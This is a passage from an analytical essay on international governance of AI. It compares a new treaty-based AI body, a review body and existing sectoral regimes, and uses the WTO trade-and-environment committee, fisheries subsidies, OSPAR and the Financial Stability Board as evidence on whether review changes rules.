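The usual objection to both plans is that states won't accept them. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick warn that treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify, and they expect binding conventions to be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term. Roberts and colleagues offer two reasons for thinking so. First, governments are rivals who see AI as a source of military and economic advantage, so they are reluctant to trust each other's promises. Second, international organisations already work badly, with overlapping mandates and procedures that haven't kept up with a larger and more varied membership.

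Trade restrictions could worsen the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States already limits exports of advanced chips to China. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that these controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. China might see little difference between them and the IAIO's trade restrictions, even though the IAIO's would serve a different purpose.

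The history of nuclear inspection is another reason for patience. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, but it gained substantial powers only after they concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. By then, states broadly agreed that nuclear weapons threatened human survival, and Roberts and colleagues see no such agreement on AI. Trager and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, whereas today's leading states have somewhat different interests in how AI is regulated.

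They reply that a strong organisation does not have to begin with a universal treaty. A small group of countries could start one and admit others later. The International Organization for Standardization has published thousands of standards without a founding treaty. Agreement can also come quickly. In late 1944, 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month. The IAIO could reassure the leading AI states by reserving board seats for them, as the IAEA does for its members with the most advanced nuclear technology.

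This answers the complaint about slow procedure better than the one about rivalry. A small group has influence only if its markets are large, and Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. If a group of countries started without the United States, its import rules would have to either exclude a great many American products, which would be very expensive, or make exceptions for them, which would defeat the purpose of the rules.

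Scholefield and colleagues accept that a treaty may require a change in how the public and politicians see the risk. Because people may respond only after AI has done concrete harm, Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report incidents now. Countries could also introduce security audits and reporting by cloud providers without waiting for a treaty, and these would later help officials enforce one. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 was concrete harm, but it has not yet produced a treaty. Their main argument for a treaty is that the risks are severe and cross borders, which is a good reason to want one but doesn't make one more likely.

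The two sides also disagree about whether there is anything physical to control. Roberts and colleagues say that AI lacks the bottlenecks in materials that make nuclear technology governable. Scholefield and colleagues reply, in effect, that advanced chips are such a bottleneck, because they come from a concentrated supply chain and officials can count them. Both are partly right, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips but running one takes far fewer, so control over chips helps less once a model has been released or stolen. A body with authority would therefore have the best chance of controlling the development of new models. It would have less control over how a bank or hospital uses an existing one, which is where supporters of the third view think older organisations do better.

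### What existing organisations already have

The Carnegie Endowment compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology. A single agency would struggle to write suitable rules for all its uses. Some technical standards, such as common methods for testing AI systems, can apply everywhere, but rules on using AI in surgery or air traffic control have to account for how each field works. Klein and Patrick therefore want existing institutions to become "as AI literate as possible, as soon as possible".

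Some existing international bodies had begun working on AI in their own fields by 2024. The IAEA was starting to work on AI in nuclear power and safety, and the World Health Organization was developing standards for its use in health. The United States had taken a similar approach at home in October 2023, when the White House ordered government departments to prepare guidance on AI for their own fields, including employment, transport and healthcare.

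Relying on existing regimes has a clear advantage in expertise. To decide whether an airline may use software whose reasoning inspectors cannot follow, officials need to know what else on the aircraft could catch an error and how pilots behave when an automatic system fails. ICAO's technical panels draw on the aviation industry for this kind of knowledge. A new AI body would understand the model better than ICAO does, but it would know much less about aircraft and pilots.

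Existing bodies also already have members. ICAO's include the United States and China, which meet there to agree on safety rules despite their rivalry elsewhere. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, has 175 members. A new body would have to recruit its members one at a time, and some would join only in return for concessions.

Older organisations may also have legal tools that took decades to build. Besides its audits, ICAO has a dispute procedure through which members can suspend the voting power of a state that doesn't comply. National laws add to its influence, as in China, which accepts a foreign pilot's licence only if the requirements for it meet ICAO's minimum standards. The International Maritime Organization's audits of its members have been compulsory since 2016, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. If either organisation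 adopted a standard for safety-critical AI, many of these tools could apply to it without a new treaty.

Aviation is therefore an awkward example for supporters of the IAIO. Trager and colleagues use it to show that certification and market access can work together, but it shows equally well that states might get the same benefit by adding AI to ICAO's existing standards. However, ICAO's powers reach governments and, through them, airlines. They reach the company that trained the model only if it wants to sell to the aviation industry and has to meet its requirements.

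The case for relying on existing regimes is much stronger in some fields than in others. The Financial Stability Board cannot make binding rules, and the biological weapons regime has no inspectors. Officials who want to rely on existing regimes have to explain what they would do where those regimes lack such powers.

### How much coordination the regimes need

Roberts and colleagues describe the present arrangement as a weak regime complex, in which many organisations work on AI but mostly in isolation. They don't think this isolation always matters. For example, diplomats who negotiate over autonomous weapons have little need to consult a committee that writes risk-management standards for businesses, because the problems are only loosely connected.

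Coordination matters more when several organisations work on the same problem. When several bodies write AI standards, for example, a company can pick whichever suits it. For such cases, Roberts and colleagues recommend shared targets, better exchange of information, partnerships between organisations and a way to resolve conflicts. The Carnegie Endowment adds that countries could report their AI laws to an international clearinghouse, much as WTO members have to declare their subsidies.

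Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their main precedent. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a strong global agreement, governments relied less on central bargaining and encouraged cities, companies and states to act within their own areas. Roberts and colleagues believe this approach has worked better, and they want AI policy to make the same change without decades of delay. They recognise that the comparison is limited because AI involves more rivalry between states and more disagreement over values. The approach also depends on governments and companies keeping their pledges, which they have sometimes failed to do on climate.

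Loose coordination still needs someone to look across the different fields. Roberts and colleagues' highest priority is an expert body that would develop common goals for the whole regime complex. This is quite close to what supporters of a review body want, though Roberts and colleagues would rather use an existing organisation. They suggested the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies and publishes rankings and indicators. Its work could put pressure on governments that compared badly. The G20 could formally ask for the results, as it has done on international tax, to make them more acceptable outside the OECD.

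They doubted that states would manage to create a UN body for this purpose. They were too pessimistic, since the General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI the following year. But the panel supports their wider argument, because anyone who now proposes another reviewer has to explain what the UN panel, the OECD and the sector organisations would leave undone.

### When AI is a side issue

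If AI is left to existing organisations, it could become a side issue in all of them. ICAO's main job is safe air travel, and the World Health Organization's is health. When money is short or a crisis comes, their officials will protect that work first. A government can also use the division of labour to avoid responsibility, because another forum could always take up the problem.

This risk is probably smallest when the AI threat falls within an organisation's main job, as cyberattacks on banks do for the Financial Stability Board. It is greater when the harm falls between the organisations' fields or begins with decisions at an AI company that none of them supervises.

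The opposite risk is that governments give an organisation too many new subjects. Steve Charnovitz, a law professor at George Washington University, made this argument about the environment and the WTO. Carleton University's *trade policy and climate change* lists his December 2021 policy brief, *A Better Transatlantic Agenda on Trade and Environment*. Kanth (2022) reported in *EU paper on trade & environment dismisses Brussels initiatives at WTO* that Charnovitz warned that "giving the WTO new jobs" would make it less likely to succeed at its real job of opening up trade and managing trade relations. The organisation was already struggling, and he saw no sense in giving it a broader mandate to fail at.

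Charnovitz thought the environment would suffer too. In his view, environmental problems are best solved in the regimes that states created for them. Fisheries bodies should deal with illegal fishing, the UN climate convention with climate change, and the agreements on waste with plastics. If those regimes are inadequate, governments should reform them instead of passing the work to trade officials, who have less expertise and less open procedures. He may have underestimated the WTO, since its members adopted an agreement on fisheries subsidies in June 2022. But trade negotiators know subsidies well, so the agreement doesn't show that they could manage fish stocks.

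Charnovitz's warning was not about AI, and it applies to some AI questions more than others. ICAO would neglect its own purpose if it refused to check software in aircraft. Asking the WTO to judge whether a frontier model is safe to release would be much closer to what he feared. His advice to use the regime that states created for the problem is also hard to follow for frontier AI, because no such regime exists. Supporters of a body with authority can take that as an argument for creating one.

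A review body would avoid some of this danger because it would do the cross-cutting work itself. It could still add to the burden on other organisations if it sent them long questionnaires and recommendations they had no staff to handle.

### The points in dispute

The three views are partly compatible, since a country could support a scientific panel, stronger sector rules and an eventual treaty all at once. But money and officials' time are limited, and where governments should spend them first depends largely on five questions of fact.

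1. Do findings move other forums? The case for a review body depends on officials elsewhere changing a rule because of what it reports. Roberts and colleagues' plan for the OECD makes a similar assumption, as it relies on expert information and peer pressure. If reports rarely have this effect, the case for authority becomes much stronger.

2. Does attention last? Supporters of a standing body expect regular meetings to keep a subject in front of governments after the news has moved on. Critics expect ministers to stop coming and junior officials to read out prepared statements. Sector organisations face the same test, since an AI task force can lose its staff as easily as a committee can lose its audience.

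3. Is someone already doing the work? If the UN's scientific panel and policy dialogue cover the side-effects of AI across regimes, a further reviewer would mostly duplicate them. If they cover AI in general and pay little attention to the rules in each field, there is still a gap to fill.

4. Would information arrive in time? The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six to seven years over a full assessment, far too long for AI. A review body would usually have to ask companies for data, while the proposed treaty would give safety institutes access during development. Even then, Trager and colleagues expect that states with leading companies would sometimes withhold technical secrets from an international organisation.

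5. Can design replace power? A body without agenda power might still get a hearing if its members also ran national agencies, or if other organisations had agreed in advance to answer its reports. Should such arrangements work, governments could have much of the benefit of authority without the treaty that they are reluctant to sign. Otherwise, a review body would have influence only when the organisations it reviewed already wanted its advice.

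## Does review change rules? The WTO Committee on Trade and Environment

Since 1995, the Committee on Trade and Environment has examined the environmental aspects of every World Trade Organization agreement. In that time, governments have changed a few of the rules it discussed and kept most of them the same. Its papers are largely public, so readers can check whether its work much influenced either result.

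Conditions at the WTO were fairly favourable for review to change rules, because the governments on the committee also sit in the WTO bodies that make decisions. An AI review body would have to persuade several organisations with different members. If review changed little even at the WTO, supporters of an AI body need a good reason to expect more from it.

### A remit across every WTO agreement

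Before the UN's 1972 environment conference in Stockholm, governments set up a group on trade and the environment under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that still forms the core of WTO rules on goods. The group first met about twenty years later, according to *Trade and Environment at the World Trade Organization* (2024), a policy brief from TESS, a research forum in Geneva. By then, a GATT panel had found against an American ban on tuna from Mexico, whose fishing boats killed dolphins. Many environmental groups concluded from the 1991 ruling that trade rules threatened their work.

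Ministers responded in April 1994 in Marrakesh, where they signed the agreements that created the WTO. The WTO's *Decision on Trade and Environment* (1994) called for a committee open to every member and gave it ten subjects, which have not changed since. Two concern whether trade restrictions in environmental treaties fit WTO rules and which body should hear disputes about them. Others cover environmental taxes and product standards, the publication of environmental measures that affect trade, poorer countries' access to markets, and exports of goods that a country bans at home. The rest are environmental policy in general, intellectual property, services, and relations with outside organisations.

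The committee may recommend changes to any WTO rule. The decision mentions three purposes in particular: helping trade and environmental measures support each other, preventing protectionism, and keeping watch on trade measures that governments adopt for environmental reasons. This is a generous remit for a review body, but it has firm limits. The committee cannot:

- change a WTO rule or give members a binding interpretation of one;
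- settle a dispute between members;
- instruct another WTO committee or a negotiating group;
- set environmental policy, since ministers confined it to trade policies and the aspects of environmental policies that significantly affect trade.

It also works by consensus, so a single government can stop a recommendation.

The committee reports to the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences. It can do no more than recommend, but the Council can act on its recommendations, and any member can also bring a proposal to the Council directly. The committee's difficulty has usually been getting its members to agree on a recommendation.

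### Trade restrictions in environmental treaties

The committee's first subject was how WTO rules apply to environmental treaties that require their members to restrict trade. The Montreal Protocol, for example, limits trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that have not joined it. A WTO member outside the protocol could argue that this restriction breaks WTO members' promise to treat each other equally. Article XX of the GATT makes an exception for measures that protect life or conserve natural resources, but nobody knew exactly how far it covered such restrictions.

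After thirteen formal meetings in two years, the committee set out its members' ideas in the WTO's *Report (1996) of the Committee on Trade and Environment* (1996). The ideas ranged from doing nothing to amending the GATT.

| Proposal | What would change | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules as they are | Nothing; WTO judges would deal with a conflict if one arose | Treaty negotiators could not know in advance which restrictions were safe |
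| Waivers | Three-quarters of members could exempt a restriction for a limited time | The WTO would be passing judgement on other treaties |
| A special rule for treaty measures | Judges would ask whether a country applied a restriction fairly, but not whether it was necessary | It could become a loophole for protectionism |
| A "coherence clause" | Treaties on an approved list would receive similar, lighter scrutiny | The WTO would have to approve treaties one at a time |
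| Different rules for treaty members and outsiders | Restrictions that treaty members had agreed among themselves would prevail over WTO rules, while those against outsiders would face tests such as necessity and proportionality | Outsiders might have good reasons not to join, and the tests could make environmental measures harder to defend |
| Guidelines | Treaty negotiators would receive advice, initially non-binding, on WTO rules | Trade officials would be second-guessing environmental experts |

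Some governments, including many from developing countries, objected because they feared that richer countries would use environmental treaties to keep out their exports or force them to join the treaties. They wanted treaties to rely first on money, technology and better access to markets. Others objected because they feared that any new test would weaken the treaties. A compromise that satisfied one side was likely to alarm the other.

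The committee recorded that its members disagreed about whether the rules needed to change, and it promised to keep the matter under review. It did agree that governments should deal with cross-border environmental problems through international cooperation. It also agreed that two members of the same treaty should consider using that treaty's procedures before bringing a dispute to the WTO, but these general statements did not change anyone's obligations.

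In November 2001, ministers launched the Doha Round, a broad set of trade negotiations that covered the relationship between WTO rules and environmental treaties. The committee began to meet in "special session", where the same members could negotiate a text for ministers to adopt. Ministers limited the talks to how WTO rules apply between countries that have joined the same treaty. This excluded the hardest part, trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty, which had caused much of the argument in 1996. Even so, the talks produced only a draft in 2011 that recorded members' different views, and ministers never adopted it.

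The members gained the right to negotiate and still could not agree, which suggests that agenda power alone would not have made the committee effective. This evidence is imperfect, because the whole Doha Round was in trouble by then, mostly over other subjects. There was also little urgency, so a government that disliked every proposal could safely wait. In 1996 only about twenty environmental treaties had trade provisions, and no country had brought a GATT or WTO dispute over one.

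### What the committee produced

The most concrete result of the 1996 report is a database. Governments were already notifying the WTO of many environmental measures under its agreements, but the notices were scattered, so the committee recommended that WTO staff put them in one place. For 2009 to 2022, TESS counted 8,661 notifications in the database, covering 18,197 measures. Most of the measures were subsidies, followed by technical regulations and import controls. Developing countries accounted for nearly half of the measures in recent years.

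When a group of WTO members began to discuss plastic pollution outside the committee, staff searched the database and found 223 relevant measures from 85 members between 1993 and 2023. This is good evidence that a reviewer's output can help another forum, but much weaker evidence that it affects rules, since the members in that group have not agreed on binding limits. The database also depends on reporting duties that the committee did not create. Governments report a technical regulation because the agreement on technical barriers requires them to, and the committee's contribution was to make the reports easier to find.

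The committee also had some success with openness. It gave fourteen intergovernmental organisations temporary observer status, later made that status permanent for those that had attended, and released many of its working papers. It could do these things because they took little more than staff time and no government had to change a law.

The committee did less well when another WTO body asked for its advice. In March 1995 the Council for Trade in Services, which oversees the WTO's agreement on services, asked it whether the agreement's environmental exception needed amending. By the end of 1996 the committee had held only exploratory discussions and had proposed no amendment. Its members had not identified an environmental measure that the existing exception would fail to cover. Perhaps no amendment was necessary, but the episode shows that a reviewer may have nothing useful to say even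 when a decision-maker asks for its advice.

Negotiations on environmental goods went badly for a different reason. The Doha mandate called for cuts to tariffs and other barriers on products that help the environment, such as equipment for renewable energy. Members made about 78 submissions to the committee's special session but reached no deal. They disagreed on which goods to include and how to reduce the barriers, and the talks have been stalled since 2011. In 2014, 46 members started separate negotiations, which stalled in 2016, again over which goods to include.

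By 2021, governments that wanted to make progress were organising outside the committee. That December, separate groups of members launched three initiatives:

- discussions on trade and environmental sustainability, with 76 members;
- a dialogue on plastic pollution, with 78 members;
- an initiative on reform of fossil fuel subsidies, with 48 members.

These groups did not need every WTO member to agree. The sustainability group had 79 members by early 2026 and had examined close to sixty topics, according to *Participants put final touches to MC14 environmental sustainability package*, a WTO news item reposted by EIN Presswire. Participants also credited the group with reviving debate in the committee, though this deserves some caution because they were describing their own work. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that the fossil fuel group produced a list of questions for governments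 to ask during the WTO's regular reviews of members' trade policies. The list makes practical use of an existing procedure, but the groups have mostly produced more discussion and voluntary guidance.

The committee has become more active since 2023. It held its first thematic session that November, on the transition to renewable energy, and members have used its meetings to question each other's policies. The EU explained its carbon charge on imports and its rules against products linked to deforestation. China, India, South Africa and several Latin American countries submitted papers that questioned such measures or asked for clearer criteria. The meetings give exporting countries a chance to complain to the government responsible, but the committee cannot require that government to change its policy.

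In February 2026, members agreed to a trial in which they would voluntarily share information about their trade and climate measures, starting at the committee's June meeting. EIN Presswire's *WTO members consider enhanced transparency on trade and climate measures* (2026) reports that Japan offered a template and stressed that it would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. That assurance probably made the trial easier for members to accept, but it also means that a government can leave out an embarrassing measure. The committee's newest result, like the database it recommended three decades ago, is a way to exchange information.

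### Comments on other people's negotiations

In 2001, ministers also gave the committee a job close to that of the AI body considered here. Paragraph 51 of the Doha Declaration asked it to act as a forum for identifying and debating the environmental aspects of all the negotiations, including those in other groups. It asked the WTO's development committee to do the same for development. The aim was for the results to properly reflect sustainable development.

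The timing made sense because negotiators can change a draft more easily than a finished agreement. WTO staff briefed the committee on the environmental side of the talks, taking agriculture, industrial goods, services and trade rules in turn, and members commented. The WTO also held a symposium on paragraph 51 in October 2005.

But the paragraph gave the committee no way to put its comments into a negotiating text, and the negotiating groups had no duty to answer them. A delegate who cared about the environmental effects of farm subsidies still had to persuade the agriculture negotiators in their own meetings. Governments that had opposed an environmental proposal in those meetings had no more reason to accept it after hearing it in the committee too.

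No well-known change in a WTO agreement came from paragraph 51. The most plausible place to look for one is the talks on trade rules, where the main environmental subject was fishing subsidies. It is hard to say how much better a stronger version would have done, because the Doha Round produced no agreed texts on most of its subjects.

### Fisheries subsidies

Governments spend large sums on fuel, boats and other support for fishing fleets. This keeps fleets fishing when their catches wouldn't cover their costs, which can leave too many boats for the available fish. Fisheries subsidies are the best candidate for a case where the committee influenced WTO rules, because members discussed them there before ministers agreed to negotiate. WTO members adopted the resulting agreement in June 2022, the first WTO agreement to focus on the environment.

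The committee's early work concentrated on agriculture. In its 1996 report, it agreed to study the environmental benefits of removing trade restrictions and subsidies in other sectors, including fisheries. Over the next few years, countries including Iceland, New Zealand and the United States used the committee to argue that fishing subsidies harmed both trade and fish stocks. Japan and South Korea replied that poor fisheries management was the real cause of overfishing. In 2001 ministers assigned the subject to the Negotiating Group on Rules, which also handled other subsidies. The Doha Declaration's section on trade and environment mentioned the planned talks, so ministers evidently saw a connection with the committee's field.

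This sequence is consistent with the committee having had some influence. The committee gave governments a place to present fishing subsidies as a trade problem, and to hear the objections, several years before the negotiations. Officials who had taken part in those debates presumably found it easier to write a mandate.

There is good reason not to give the committee much more credit than that. The same sentence in the 1996 report also listed tropical and other natural resource products, textiles, forest products, environmental services and non-ferrous metals. None of these led to a WTO agreement on the environment, so something besides the committee's attention must explain why fisheries did.

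Part of the answer is probably commercial. Countries with lightly subsidised fleets were competing against heavily subsidised ones, so they had an economic as well as an environmental reason to want limits. The WTO also already had rules on subsidies, which negotiators could start from. The evidence came largely from outside the committee. In the early 1990s the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had estimated that the world's fishing fleets cost tens of billions of dollars a year more to run than they earned, and environmental groups such as WWF had taken up the issue.

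In 2015, governments adopted the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which called for a ban on certain harmful fishing subsidies by 2020. WTO ministers renewed their commitment to an agreement in 2017, but members missed the deadline by two years. The 2022 agreement came more than 25 years after the 1996 report, and members spent over 20 of those years negotiating in another group. The committee probably helped to get fisheries subsidies onto the WTO's agenda, but other bodies did most of the work of turning the subject into an agreement.

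That agreement bans subsidies for illegal or unreported fishing, for fishing of overfished stocks (unless the subsidy or other measures help to rebuild them), and for fishing on parts of the high seas where no regional body has authority. Ministers left out a ban on general subsidies that create too many boats, because they couldn't agree on exemptions for poorer countries and other details.

The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, after two-thirds of WTO members had accepted it (WTO, *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*). In July 2026, India became the 123rd member to accept it (Ambey, *India joins WTO fisheries subsidies agreement, becomes 123rd member*). This was a significant gain because India had spent years pressing for better protection for small-scale fishers.

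A separate Committee on Fisheries Subsidies now oversees the agreement. By late October 2026, 28 members had submitted 78 notifications, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). More members should eventually report, though the EU can report once on behalf of all its countries. At the meeting covered in that article, the committee reviewed notifications for the first time and heard its first report from the FAO. A fund to help poorer members comply had approved 43 grants, worth about $5.1 million. These steps suggest that governments have started to apply the agreement, but they don't yet show that any government has cut a harmful subsidy. It is too early to look for an effect on fish stocks.

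The agreement will also expire in September 2029, four years after it entered into force, unless members adopt more comprehensive rules by then or the General Council decides otherwise. Ministers failed to agree on the additional rules in February 2024 and again in March 2026, but they did agree to continue talking and to aim for recommendations at their next conference.

Negotiators with the right to draft rules also seem to spend a long time discussing them. Ambassador Ramsammy, who chairs the WTO's fisheries subsidies negotiations, has planned three "Fish Weeks" by the end of 2027. He described the first, in September 2026, as a chance to find common ground and "not the moment for decision-making", according to EIN Presswire's *Rules Negotiating Group Chair reports on fisheries subsidies negotiations, next steps* (2026). After the second, in November, Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO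 fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) reported that subsidies for fleets that fish far from home could be a major issue when full negotiations restart in 2027.

### What the judges changed

In the committee's 1996 report, most delegations that spoke on the matter said the GATT did not allow a country to restrict imports on its own initiative to protect natural resources outside its territory. While the committee debated, WTO judges soon heard a case that tested this view. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect sea turtles from drowning in nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban.

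In October 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, decided that the ban could fall under the GATT's exception for conserving natural resources. The turtles were endangered, and some migrated through American waters. The judges avoided a general ruling on resources outside a country's territory. But they found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, because it had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with those that complained, and had expected others to adopt much the same programme as its own. The United States then made the ban more flexible and offered to negotiate. Malaysia challenged the revised version, but the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

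These rulings changed trade law in ways the committee had been unable to. John Knox, an American law professor, argued in *The Judicial Resolution of Conflicts Between Trade and the Environment* (2004) that the Appellate Body had changed how trade law treats environmental measures, while governments had only discussed such changes. Although the WTO's members never amended Article XX, a government that wants to protect wildlife through its import rules has more legal room than most delegations in the committee thought it should have.

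The difference in procedure explains much of this. Any one member can block a recommendation from the committee, whereas a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Judges also have to decide the case in front of them, while a committee can always postpone a difficult subject to its next meeting.

The judges did refer to the committee in the 1998 ruling. They noted that it had not yet made specific recommendations on these questions, so they had to interpret the existing text. They also quoted its 1996 statement in favour of international cooperation when they explained why the United States should have negotiated. The statement had not changed anyone's obligations, but it became part of the reasoning in a binding decision. It was probably not essential, because the judges also cited the Rio Declaration on environment and development and several treaties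 to make the same point.

An AI review body couldn't rely on judges in the same way. Judges need a government to bring a complaint and a treaty to give them jurisdiction, and no court has jurisdiction over the effects of AI in every regime. Even the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Some members set up a substitute in 2020, but it binds only those that joined.

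### Why members agreed on so little

Critics judged the committee harshly early on. In 1997, Steve Charnovitz, who later warned against giving the WTO new jobs, wrote that two years of talks "had yielded little output". For other review bodies, the reasons for the low output are more useful than the verdict.

Gregory Shaffer, an American law professor, interviewed the main participants and studied thousands of pages of documents. His paper *The World Trade Organization under Challenge* compares three explanations of the committee's record. The first is that governments controlled the committee and used it to pursue their own interests. The second is that trade officials and WTO staff who favoured free markets captured it, with support from large companies. The third is that pressure from campaign groups shaped it. He found that the first explained the record best, provided one also considers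 conflicts inside governments. Internal divisions in the United States and the EU, the two most powerful members, contributed significantly to the stalemate.

Shaffer therefore doubted that a different membership would have solved the problem. Some environmental groups wanted a direct role in WTO decisions, but groups from richer and poorer countries disagreed in much the same ways as their governments, and those from poorer countries would have had fewer representatives. He also objected to judging the committee only by whether it amended WTO law. He thought its main legacy would be a more open WTO and better coordination between trade and environment officials, within and between governments.

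He may be right about coordination, but the committee's effect on it is hard to measure. A trade ministry that starts to consult its environment ministry could draft better rules for years without anyone crediting the committee. The ministry might also have started consulting because of the 1999 street protests in Seattle, which Shaffer describes, or because its parliament demanded it. His argument is a good reason not to assume the committee had no effect, but it doesn't show that the effect was large.

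Melissa Gabler's *Norms, Institutions and Social Learning* (2010) puts more weight on ideas. Governments' interests are not completely fixed before a meeting, and officials can change their minds when they hear new evidence. Gabler argues that the committee integrated environmental aims into trade policy only weakly because the WTO's norms and institutions shaped what its members could learn from each other. The committee's founding documents give this some support. Ministers told it to protect an open trading system and excluded environmental policy as such from its remit. When one member proposed in 1996 that governments review the environmental effects of their trade agreements, others replied that the subject was outside the WTO's competence.

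The history of one of the ten subjects helps to compare the two explanations. Developing countries had long complained about imports of dangerous products that the exporting country banned at home. In 1996 the committee recommended gathering more information and wanted to avoid duplicating the work of other organisations. Two years later, governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention, under which an importing country can refuse listed hazardous chemicals and exporting countries must respect its decision. Many of the same governments thus agreed on a binding rule in a forum that dealt with chemicals, which fits Gabler's emphasis on the setting. But Shaffer's explanation can also account for this, since many exporters had already accepted a voluntary version and the binding one required fairly little more of them.

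The two explanations lead to different advice for an AI review body. If Shaffer is right, its reports would achieve little where powerful governments, or ministries within them, want incompatible things, and a right to put items before other organisations would not change that. Its best prospects would be subjects like fisheries subsidies, where some governments already had an economic reason to act. If Gabler is right, much would depend on who sat on the body and what its founders told it to protect. The WTO committee, made up of trade officials, tended to ask whether an environmental measure would restrict trade. Officials whose job was to promote their countries' AI companies might similarly ask whether a safety measure would restrict those companies.

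## How findings reach bodies that can act: finance and the oceans

The WTO's environment committee changed few WTO rules, although the governments on it also made the WTO's decisions. Some other bodies with limited powers have done better. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has no legal authority, and a yearly UN meeting on the oceans can only debate and make suggestions, yet both contributed to binding rules that governments adopted elsewhere. Research on how institutions affect each other helps explain why.

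### Three routes from one institution to another

Influence travels between institutions by three main routes, according to Oberthür and Gehring (2006), in *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance*.

- **New knowledge.** Officials in one institution learn from another's research or copy an arrangement that works. When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, they drew on the Montreal Protocol's system for dealing with countries that break its rules. The two institutions need no members in common, and a campaign group or a staff member can carry the idea across.
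- **New commitments.** Governments that accept an obligation in one forum have reason to want the same rule in another. Several regional agreements banned trade in hazardous waste before the global Basel Convention did, and they strongly influenced it. This route requires the two institutions to share at least some members and subjects.
- **Changed behaviour.** One institution's rules change what companies or citizens do, and this helps or hinders another institution without any decision on its part. When the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, companies used more of certain fluorinated gases, which warm the climate and which the Kyoto Protocol was meant to limit.

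Oberthür and Gehring also describe a purely physical route, as when a healthier fish stock affects other species, but their team did not study it. A body that only reviews creates no obligations, so it depends mainly on new knowledge.

Starting from six international regimes, including the WTO, and five EU environmental laws, the team found 163 cases in which one institution had affected another. About half worked through changed behaviour, about 40% through new commitments, and roughly 10% through new knowledge. The true share for knowledge may be higher, because learning is hard to detect. Even so, a review body seems to rely on the least common of the three routes.

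A clear majority of the cases were helpful, and only about a quarter did harm. When both institutions dealt with the environment, more than 80% of the cases were helpful. But when one belonged to another field, such as trade, most were harmful, probably because the institutions had different aims and different supporters. An AI review body would work mostly across fields, so it would find plenty of conflicts, but the officials it reported them to would have little reason to agree on a solution.

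A reviewer could also look for opportunities that governments miss. In the data, governments responded collectively to most of the harmful cases but to only about a fifth of the helpful ones. In *Interplay*, Gehring and Oberthür (2008) suggest that people react more strongly to losses than to possible gains, and that someone should look for ways to build on what already works. For example, a reviewer working across sectors might be the first to notice if a test for AI software in aircraft also suited medical devices.

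Oberthür and Gehring say that the sample behind these numbers is not statistically representative, and the project ended in 2003. The team collected cases in which influence had occurred, so the data can't show how often an institution publishes a report that everyone ignores.

Oberthür (2009), in *Interplay management*, compared ways of getting other institutions to take environmental concerns seriously. He saw the most potential in changing the mandates of individual institutions and developing guidance under general international law, and much less in joint initiatives between institutions or a stronger environmental organisation above them. If the same is true of AI, an amendment requiring aviation or health officials to consider AI risks could achieve more than a new body that sent them reports.

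### Why committees that draft decisions gain influence

A committee can shape a decision without the power to make it if its members write the draft. Giesen, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Specialized Committees of International Organizations an Important Source of Organizational Autonomy*, a study that first appeared online in 2025, explain how this works even when the committee consists entirely of government officials who defend their countries' interests:

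1. A committee with a narrow task has little room for package deals, in which a country gives way on one subject to gain on another. Its members need some other basis for agreement.
2. Governments send experts, because a general diplomat would struggle to argue with other countries' specialists.
3. The experts disagree about what their countries want, but they share professional standards that rule out some options as unworkable.
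4. Senior officials then receive a text that every country's experts have accepted. Reopening it would take time, and a change that helps one country usually hurts another, so they tend to adopt it.

The process can fail because a proposal that had only majority support in the committee is likely to meet the same opposition higher up, and a government that strongly dislikes it may prefer no decision.

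Giesen and colleagues tested the idea on a protected area in the Atlantic. In 2016 BirdLife International, a conservation group, took a proposal to OSPAR, the commission through which fifteen European countries and the EU protect the North-East Atlantic. Satellite tracking had shown that millions of seabirds feed in an area of the high seas larger than France. Marine experts from the member states assessed the evidence, and OSPAR's biodiversity committee drafted a decision.

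The experts agreed on everything except the seabed. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal wanted to protect it, while Denmark, Iceland and Norway wanted to keep the option of exploiting it. OSPAR normally decides by consensus, which tends to favour the reluctant countries, and in 2021 it protected only the water. But it also declared its intention to include the seabed, and it did so in 2023.

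Giesen and colleagues attribute this to the experts' assessment, which every country had accepted. According to the assessment, life near the surface depends on life on the seabed, so the reluctant countries had to argue against a document their own experts had approved. This account of one decision is persuasive, but the researchers chose the case because it was typical of their theory, so it doesn't show how often committees have this effect.

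They did find that the necessary conditions are common. In their data on twenty financial and environmental organisations in 2017, more than half of the committees dealt only with scientific or technical matters, and more than two-thirds consisted of government experts.

A body that does not prepare decisions lacks most of this influence. Giesen and colleagues exclude purely advisory committees from their theory and warn that decision-makers may not take such advice seriously. They also expect committees with broad tasks to have less influence, because their members share less expertise. An AI review body with a broad mandate and no right to draft decisions would have both disadvantages.

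### The Financial Stability Board's charter and members

The FSB is a partial exception because it has considerable influence despite its broad task and lack of legal force. Its position rests on the short *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), which G20 leaders endorsed at their summit in Los Cabos, Mexico. Under its articles of association, members can withdraw from any activity or decision that conflicts with their own laws or policies.

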